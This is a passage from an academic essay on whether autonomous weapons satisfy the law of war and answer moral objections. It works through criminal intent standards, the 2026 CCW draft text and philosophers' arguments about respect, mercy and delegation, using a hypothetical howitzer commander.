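Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach a much stricter conclusion in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). They draw on administrative law, which requires an official with power over people to consider the case in front of him. A licensing officer who refuses every application from a certain street under a rule he made last year, without looking at the forms, has acted unlawfully even if most of his refusals are right. Lieblich and Benvenisti think armies hold a similar power over the individuals they attack, so someone who fixes the conditions for killing in advance and leaves a machine to apply them has given up the discretion she was supposed to exercise.

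If Lieblich and Benvenisti are right, the decision to deploy comes too early to satisfy the law, however carefully the deployer made it. Sari grants that their position is coherent but notes that most states don't hold it. It is also hard to confine to machines, because an artillery officer who follows a standing order to shell a crossroads every night at ten isn't considering individual cases either. Lieblich and Benvenisti might answer that the officer could still stop if he saw an ambulance there, and the commander's munitions couldn't. That difference is a good reason for the duty to suspend attacks, but it's less clear that it creates a duty to think about each enemy soldier before killing him.

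Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, helps explain why people's intuitions differ. In fighting between armies, the law of war lets soldiers attack people because of the category they belong to. Human rights law, which governs policing, requires force against each person to be justified by what that person is doing. A weapon that matches people to a profile can at best make the kind of judgment that the law of war requires. Brehm therefore wants humans to limit such attacks in time and space, so that they can notice when circumstances have changed and respond.

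So the same sentry gun could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Along a front line, "enemy soldier" may be reason enough to fire. At a border crossing in peacetime, an officer may shoot someone only if that person poses a serious threat and nothing milder will work. A profile can't establish either. In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) says that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort. Ceballos's use of his pistol was unlawful for much the same reason. He had decided that anyone who opened the door could be shot, and a householder has no right to decide that about a category of people.

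### Criminal intent and the lorry driver

An unlawful attack isn't always a crime. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander intentionally directed an attack against the lorry driver.

Article 30 of the Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for a crime. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This is broader than the everyday meaning of intention because it includes some foreseen side effects. Judges in the *Bemba* case decided in 2009 that it includes such side effects only if the person regards them as virtually certain, and that recklessness, or going ahead despite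 a known risk, isn't enough.

The commander meant to launch the munitions. If each strike had a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong thing, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in six strikes was:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.265

She had about a three in four chance of making no mistakes, so she was far from virtually certain of making one. But the general with 60 strikes can be about 95 per cent sure that at least one will go wrong. That might come close to being aware that a civilian will die in the ordinary course of events.

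But the crime also requires that she meant civilians to be the *object* of the attack. Sari cites the court's 2019 *Ntaganda* judgment, in which the judges took "directing" an attack to include selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack. The general selected combatants, and foreseeing that a few strikes will hit civilians by mistake doesn't make civilians her intended target. The court would more easily convict the commander who attacks every match in the town, where about half the matches are civilians, because she has accepted civilians as targets in order to hit the fighters among them. Prosecutors also couldn't use transferred intent against the howitzer commander, because the intention they would have to transfer was lawful.

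Marta Bo examines this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in Light of the Mens Rea of the War Crime of Attacking Civilians in the ICC Statute* (2021). *Mens rea* is the state of mind that a crime requires. People who use these weapons will seldom want to hit civilians, so the most important cases are those in which they knowingly risk doing so. Many of these people have the required state of mind only if the crime extends to recklessness, rather than requiring purpose or virtual certainty.

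Some authority outside the Rome Statute supports the wider version. Under Additional Protocol I, it is a grave breach to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack that causes death or serious injury. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case, about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, that acting wilfully includes acting recklessly. It also said that indiscriminate attacks may count as direct attacks on civilians. Suppose a report on the commander's desk had warned that the munitions often mistook lorries for howitzers, and she launched them without reading past the summary or caring what the report said. She might be guilty of attacking civilians under the *Galić* standard, but probably not under *Bemba*'s reading of Article 30.

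The wider standard would close part of the responsibility gap, but it wouldn't strengthen the deployment argument, because convicting the commander of recklessness means blaming her for a death she didn't intend. If she had read the report, tested the munitions in similar country and had good reason to think the problem was fixed, she would not be guilty under either standard, even though the driver would still have died.

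### What governments have agreed

The group of experts negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced a new draft text on 5 June 2026. Sari reports that its definition of an autonomous weapon covers a weapon even if humans have set the characteristics of its possible targets, but excludes it if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A government that accepts this definition can hardly also claim that the deployer of an autonomous weapon chose a specific target, such as the gun by the orchard.

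The draft then says that humans must exercise judgment and control to uphold compliance with the law, but this doesn't have to be constant or direct. How much is needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. States must operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". People remain responsible for their decisions throughout the weapon's life, because they can't transfer responsibility to a machine.

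Sari finds two ways to read this. It may mean that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable, as long as the result complies with the law and someone is accountable for it. Or it may mean that a human must personally make certain assessments in every case. The commander would satisfy the first reading if her munitions were accurate enough. The second might require her to use the ICRC's method and assess every possible strike beforehand, or to have someone watch the munitions' sensors. Several governments have complained that the phrase about human judgment is vague and doesn't clearly reflect existing law.

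The group's 2023 report had already said that states should, when necessary, limit what a weapon may attack, how long it operates, over how large an area and on what scale. The ICRC wants a treaty to make such limits binding. It also wants people to be able to supervise weapons and switch them off or, failing that, weapons to disable themselves once they no longer serve the purpose of the launch. Neither the report nor the ICRC's proposal gives a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. Two hours over one valley might be acceptable, but the munitions that wait on the ground for six months almost certainly wouldn't be, because nobody could foresee everything that might drive past them.

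In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but still wanted it to ban weapons that target people and limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The review conference in November didn't go that far. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Anews reports that the experts' new two-year mandate lets them recommend whether the instrument they draft should be a binding protocol. It also reports that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument.

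Until states agree on new binding rules, Article 57 remains the main rule on what the deployer has to check. It required her to verify that the vehicle was a howitzer, whether she wanted to kill the gunner and the rest of the crew or only to destroy the gun.

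## If the deaths are intended, do the moral objections fail?

Suppose the howitzer commander did everything the law required and meant the gun crews to die. Many people who dislike the idea of machines killing humans would still object to her attack. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* argues that it makes no sense to object that only humans can ethically decide to take a life. He holds that autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people have given them, so whenever one kills, "a human has decided to kill".

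The deployment argument can serve as a moral defence. It succeeds against the objection that no human intended the enemy to die, but critics have other objections.

### Did anyone have the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules. Burri answered this by leaving the judgment to the commander. The second is that a machine can't attack targets for the right reasons, even if it always attacks the right ones.

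They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When a neighbouring state populated mostly by that group invades his country, he joins the army and kills scores of invaders out of hatred. He kills only people he is permitted to kill, yet something seems badly wrong with what he does. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in hurting people but never treats the harm he does as a reason to stop. If it would be troubling to send him to war even though he fights lawfully, it should be troubling to send a machine, which can't act for moral reasons either.

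A defender of the weapons can reply that we should ask about the deployer's reasons, not the weapon's, just as we ask about a rifleman's reasons and not his rifle's. Purves and colleagues reject the comparison. In a passage Heller quotes, they say an autonomous weapon isn't inert, because "its purpose is precisely to make decisions about who should live or die". It does the job a soldier would otherwise do, and we expect a soldier to have reasons of his own, however good his general's are.

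Their answer is somewhat convincing when applied to a machine that works out for itself whether anyone has to die. It is much less convincing when applied to the commander's munitions, which only compare shapes and heat with a profile. If the munitions' selections aren't decisions, we can assess only the commander's reasons, and wanting to stop the shelling is a good reason.

It is less clear that anyone had a reason for killing the gunner's crew. The commander's reason for killing howitzer crews applied to them, just as a hospital's reason for vaccinating all its nurses applies to a nurse its managers have never met. But the commander had no reason to kill them rather than the crew 200 metres away.

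A machine's lack of a reason to pick one target over another isn't a fault in itself, since a sniper may also have no reason to shoot the taller of two officers. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, calls the decision to attack enemy combatants a macro-choice and the machine's selection of one combatant over another a micro-choice. He argues that the micro-choice doesn't violate the victim's dignity, since killing in war is already impersonal. When a mortar shell kills a soldier, often the only explanation is that he was a combatant who happened to be near where it landed.

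Unlike the commander, the sniper can notice a reason against killing the person in front of him. If the gunner's crew had stopped firing and were carrying a wounded man towards the road with their hands up, a sniper could have seen that the usual reason for killing them no longer applied. Even a soldier who kills out of hatred could have seen it, though he might not have cared. The commander had good reasons for the attack, but she couldn't reconsider them in light of facts about this crew that she would never learn. If Purves and colleagues are objecting to that inability, their objection doesn't require the munition to be a decision-maker.

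Some philosophers would reject the objection altogether. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. In one, which goes back to Aquinas, the morality of a killing depends on the killer's intentions. In the other, it depends on whether the person killed had become liable to attack, for example by being responsible for an unjust threat. Someone in the second tradition can say that the soldier who acted out of hatred is a terrible man who did nothing impermissible. According to Heller, Purves and colleagues themselves accept that the lack of right reasons might not be enough to rule out autonomous weapons if using them would reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000.

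### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's objection is about the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He starts from an article in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why the laws of war forbid some attacks even when they would save lives. Nagel's principle is that whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that it does. Shooting at a soldier who is firing at you meets this condition, but bombing his family to break his morale doesn't, because it treats them as part of his situation.

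Sparrow thinks we owe people an interpersonal relationship even while we are trying to kill them. Before attacking someone, we have to consider whether he might be a noncombatant with a right to be left alone, and in doing so we acknowledge that he is human. When a robot launches the attack, nobody has that relationship with the target.

Sparrow concedes that an officer can have this relationship herself if the robot is only her means of killing, just as someone who lays a mine perhaps can. He adds that the comparison may make us more uncomfortable with mines rather than less uncomfortable with robots. Still, if the commander intended the gunner's death, even in a general way, Sparrow's stronger argument doesn't apply to her.

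Sparrow has a weaker argument that does. Respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, and people at different times have disagreed about what counts as mutilation, but we still think it wrong because it expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes it to show that most people already see killing by robot as profoundly disrespectful. If so, the commander did have a relationship with the gunner, but a disrespectful one.

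The deployment argument can't refute this version of the objection, and even strengthens it. Stepping on a grave is an insult if done on purpose but not if done by accident. Likewise, if sending a machine to kill people is an insult, the insult is worse when the officer fully intends the machine to kill them.

Defenders of the weapons often point out that a missile does the same damage whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow replies that they can't judge only the missile if they also say the officer kills by means of the robot. Her weapon would then be the robot and not just the missile it carries, so we would have to judge the robot.

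Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who helped develop the argument about right reasons, published a response to Sparrow in 2016. They argued that he had found no real difference between autonomous weapons and the ones armies already use, because a cruise missile doesn't convey respect for its victims either. They also argued that respect can favour autonomous weapons. If an army could permissibly send soldiers, but would kill fewer civilians by sending machines, sending the machines seems consistent with respecting everyone involved.

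Sparrow answered them in a rejoinder, "Robots as 'Evil Means'?", but his original paper already suggests how he might meet both points. On convention, he compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions. People once thought those weapons legitimate too, so our present acceptance of cruise missiles proves little. On civilian deaths, he says that a ban would concern the use of the weapons, not their effects. Displaying enemy corpses would be disrespectful even if it shortened a war.

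I think Jenkins and Purves's first point is the harder one for Sparrow to answer. A convention can condemn robots and permit missiles without any deeper difference between them, but then the objection lasts only as long as the convention. If people became used to autonomous weapons over 20 years, the gunner's death would no longer express contempt. Sparrow admits that this version of the case against the weapons is much weaker than critics might like, though he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

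Heller doubts that the victims care, because someone about to die from a bomb can't know whether a person or a machine released it. But this doesn't answer Sparrow, because a dead soldier can't know what happens to his corpse either, and mistreating it is still wrong.

MacIntosh goes further and thinks some people would prefer to be killed by a machine. Someone facing capture might choose a quick death by robot over a slow beheading. A victim's anguish may also be worse when the killer is a human who could show pity and doesn't. Death by machine would be more like dying in a natural disaster. But this comfort is hard to reconcile with the deployment argument, because nobody sends a natural disaster. If the gunner had seen the munition coming and known that a commander had sent it to kill howitzer crews, he would have had no reason to think nobody wanted him dead.

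MacIntosh's other examples are better. In one, fighters are about to overrun your village and an automatic sentry gun is the only defence. Surely you should switch it on, even if death by robot is undignified. He also suggests that an army might have a duty to respect its enemies' own ideas about dignity, which could rule out robots in some wars. That is close to Sparrow's view about conventions, except that the convention would be the enemy's.

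### Authority to kill

Some critics think the commander lacked the authority to leave the killing to a machine, whatever she intended. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, wanted a human to "decide afresh" each time force might be used. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for a ban, thinks nobody can legitimately give an automated process the authority to kill, and that each use of force needs an informed human decision. He wouldn't be satisfied with an operator who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen without the time or information to think about them.

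The commander's decision at launch doesn't meet this demand, however clearly she intended the crews to die, because it was a single decision covering up to six strikes. Heller would say that she delegated nothing, because a munition that makes no decisions can't take one over from her. But Asaro's requirement is about what humans have to decide, so it applies whether or not we call what the munition does a decision.

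It is harder to say why each strike needs a fresh decision. MacIntosh complains that Asaro hasn't argued for his position in depth. He says Asaro appeals partly to the dignity of the victims and partly to public morality, which Asaro thinks the law should respect even before it is written into a treaty. MacIntosh thinks we want *moral* control, not human control. He says we would choose a good robot that would kill only the deserving over a bad person who would kill someone undeserving. This is a fair point, but the choice is rarely between those two, and the commander's munitions could not distinguish people who deserved to be killed from people who didn't.

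Michael Skerker, with Purves and Jenkins, tried to supply the missing reason in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020). On their view, soldiers on opposing sides have something like a contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human combatants, who can understand what a life is worth. A combatant who gains the privilege of killing enemies this way can't pass it on to a machine. Similarly, a patient who consents to an operation gives her surgeon permission to cut her open, but the surgeon can't pass that permission on to his brother, even if the brother is just as skilful.

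This objection doesn't depend on anyone lacking an intention, since the surgeon may have intended the operation that his brother carries out. Skerker and his colleagues are also sceptical of Sparrow's stronger argument. In a passage that Heller quotes, they doubt that an autonomous weapon can break the relationship between the deployer and the target unless it is a full moral agent. They still insist that even a sophisticated weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would lack the moral agency needed to use lethal force.

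Those two claims are hard to combine in the howitzer case. If the munitions are the commander's instruments, she used her own privilege to attack enemy soldiers and didn't transfer it to the munitions, just as a surgeon who operates with a robotic instrument doesn't transfer the patient's consent to the instrument. The contract would need an explicit term to exclude such instruments, and nobody has written the contract down. If asked, the gunner might have wanted a rule against weapons that can't recognise surrender, and cared less about whether a human was aiming.

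### The chance to spare someone

Leveringhaus has an objection that holds even if we treat the weapon as only carrying out human decisions. Soldiers have often failed to attack enemies they were ordered to attack. For Leveringhaus, this ability to refuse distinguishes human agency from the artificial agency of a weapon. Once an autonomous weapon has made its micro-choice, it will kill. If an army removes people from the point where force is delivered, no one can revise the decision to kill.

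Suppose the commander had sent soldiers with rockets, and the one near the orchard found the gunner shaving. The gunner was a lawful target, so the soldier was entitled to fire. The soldier might have fired, or he might have found that he couldn't and crept away. The commander couldn't have made that choice for him at launch. She might have decided to spare all howitzer crews, but only someone looking at this gunner could have decided to spare him in particular.

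The deployment argument doesn't answer Leveringhaus's objection, because he already assumes that somebody intended the death. He objects that nobody could reconsider it.

Leveringhaus argues that it is reasonable to object that nobody could spare the combatants, even though they have no moral claim that the enemy not kill them. Rights aren't all that matters, on this view. Pity and mercy are good motives, and it can be better not to kill someone even when killing them is permissible. This is particularly true in war, where people become targets simply by being combatants, often without having done anything.

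Leveringhaus admits that modern weapons had already made refusal difficult. During NATO's war over Kosovo, pilots flew at 15,000 feet and released their bombs at coordinates they had received, without seeing anyone. But a pilot still had to decide to press the button. An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon may have almost no chance to override it in practice. Leveringhaus is willing to say that such a weapon is then nearly as troubling as one with no operator, and that many accepted weapons are worse than we usually think.

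Leveringhaus's larger concession is that other benefits can outweigh the lost chance to spare the gunner, because doing so would have been good but not obligatory. As an invented example, suppose that in 100 attacks on howitzers, human soldiers would spare four crews of three men each but kill six civilians by mistake. The munitions would kill all four crews but only two civilians. Using them would therefore save four civilians and kill 12 enemy soldiers whom human soldiers would have spared. Those 12 could also have gone back to shelling the next day. He says only that the humanitarian gain must be high and that defenders of the weapons have to prove it.

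Heller thinks critics who rely on human mercy have an idealised soldier in mind. In a firefight most soldiers want to survive, and few have time to think about the value of the life they are about to take. Soldiers who kill from a distance aren't necessarily more thoughtful. Heller quotes a drone operator who said that killing people "is like squashing an ant" and that afterwards he would go for pizza. Soldiers who are free to refrain from a permitted killing are also free to commit a forbidden one, and fear and anger push them towards it.

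This is a good argument against assuming that soldiers will behave better than machines. It is less effective against Leveringhaus, who only needs to claim that people can refrain and sometimes do. Sparrow also warns against using real soldiers as the standard. If most soldiers negligently kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that doesn't excuse a soldier who kills two. But his point is about duties to civilians, and Heller could reply that somebody still has to choose whether to send soldiers or machines.

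### When it is better not to choose

MacIntosh uses the objection to argue for the opposite conclusion. He prefers the grenade to the shrapnel because anyone choosing among moral equals would have to choose arbitrarily and would find it agonising.

But suppose the attacker knows that one man in the room is a father, another is a psychopath, and a third is unlikely ever to harm anyone again. MacIntosh says the attacker should then choose carefully, killing the psychopath and only wounding the others. So randomness is better when the attacker knows of no relevant differences among the people he might kill.

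The commander knew of none among the 32 crews, which seems to put her in the grenade case. But she was ignorant partly because of the weapon. Six soldiers might have discovered that one crew was trying to surrender, or that one gunner looked about 15. Someone who chooses not to find out can't defend a random method by saying she didn't know. If looking was impossible or would have led to many deaths, MacIntosh's defence is stronger.

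MacIntosh gives another example in which he thinks the people involved shouldn't know too much. In a firing squad, each member can tell himself that someone else fired the fatal shot. MacIntosh imagines a group of operators who each launch an autonomous drone at the same target. If they could all see whose drone was likely to be the fatal one, each might recall his own in turn until none was left. MacIntosh concludes that they shouldn't have the option to recall their drones, because the killing has to be carried out. Leveringhaus might conclude that they should have it, because if every person who learns that he will be the killer decides not to be, that may be evidence about whether they should kill the target.

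### Killing by system

Heller claims that the weapons don't decide and only execute human rules. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, call this "true but incomplete". An army has to train AI-enabled weapons as well as program them. The weapons improve by making mistakes, and in war those mistakes kill people. Their makers also update them often, which makes it hard to check that they still work as intended. So a human may decide to deploy a weapon without understanding that decision very well.

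Their main objection would apply even if he did understand. They think highly systematic killing changes how people regard their enemies and themselves. During the Vietnam War, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead. Soldiers therefore had an incentive to count anyone in loose black clothes as an enemy, and many civilians died. Those soldiers meant to kill the people they shot, but that did not make the killings less objectionable.

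Renic and Schwarz explain what happens to the killers using three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman found weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people hand their judgment to a superior, and an operator may defer in the same way to a computer whose judgment seems superior. Routinisation turns killing into a series of technical tasks, so moral questions have fewer chances to come up. Dehumanisation makes victims seem to lack the status that would protect them. The perpetrator also loses part of his own status, because he no longer acts on his own values.

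This could happen to the howitzer commander. Before her first attack she asks who might be in the area, and she lies awake afterwards. By the fortieth, she checks that the match threshold is green, signs, and thinks no more about it. She still intends howitzer crews to die, and the deployment argument applies exactly as it did to the first attack, but she has lost the habit of asking whether she ought to have that intention.

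Renic and Schwarz's most relevant real example is the American drone programme. Officials first defended it as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but Renic and Schwarz say standards fell as strikes became routine. President Obama later said he had to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". Renic and Schwarz also discuss genocides, but they say autonomous weapons aren't morally close to them.

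Heller replies that most objections of this type condemn too much, because they apply to killing by humans as well. People under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are no less faceless to the crew than a machine's victims, and most drone strikes have targeted men whose names nobody knew. Renic and Schwarz are open to this reply because humans did the killing in all their examples. They accept that autonomous weapons continue an older trend, but say that the weapons make it worse.

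That is a prediction about how armies will behave, and history alone can't establish it. Machines might also prevent some atrocities, since they don't take revenge. People also make many honest mistakes. Renic and Schwarz cite a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. Their worry is most convincing where a machine has to infer who the enemy is from patterns of data, as in counterterrorism or urban fighting. It applies only weakly to a single two-hour search for self-propelled guns, but more strongly to an army that makes forty such searches a week.

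The table sorts the objections by whether they require that no human intended the death, and gives the assumption on which each depends most.

| Objection | Requires that no human intended the death? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stands in a human relationship to the victim (Sparrow's stronger argument) | Yes | The weapon itself does the killing |
| The machine can't act for the right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | No | The machine makes decisions of its own, or someone must be able to respond to facts about this victim |
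| Sending a machine to kill people expresses contempt (Sparrow's weaker argument) | No | Convention partly determines what respect requires |
| Each use of force needs a fresh human decision (Asaro) | No | One decision can't cover several strikes |
| Soldiers give up their immunity only to other humans (Skerker and colleagues) | No | The machine is more than the deployer's instrument |
| Nobody can spare this person (Leveringhaus) | No | Mercy matters even towards people one may kill |
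| Systematic killing degrades victims and killers (Renic and Schwarz) | No | Autonomous weapons make killing more systematic |
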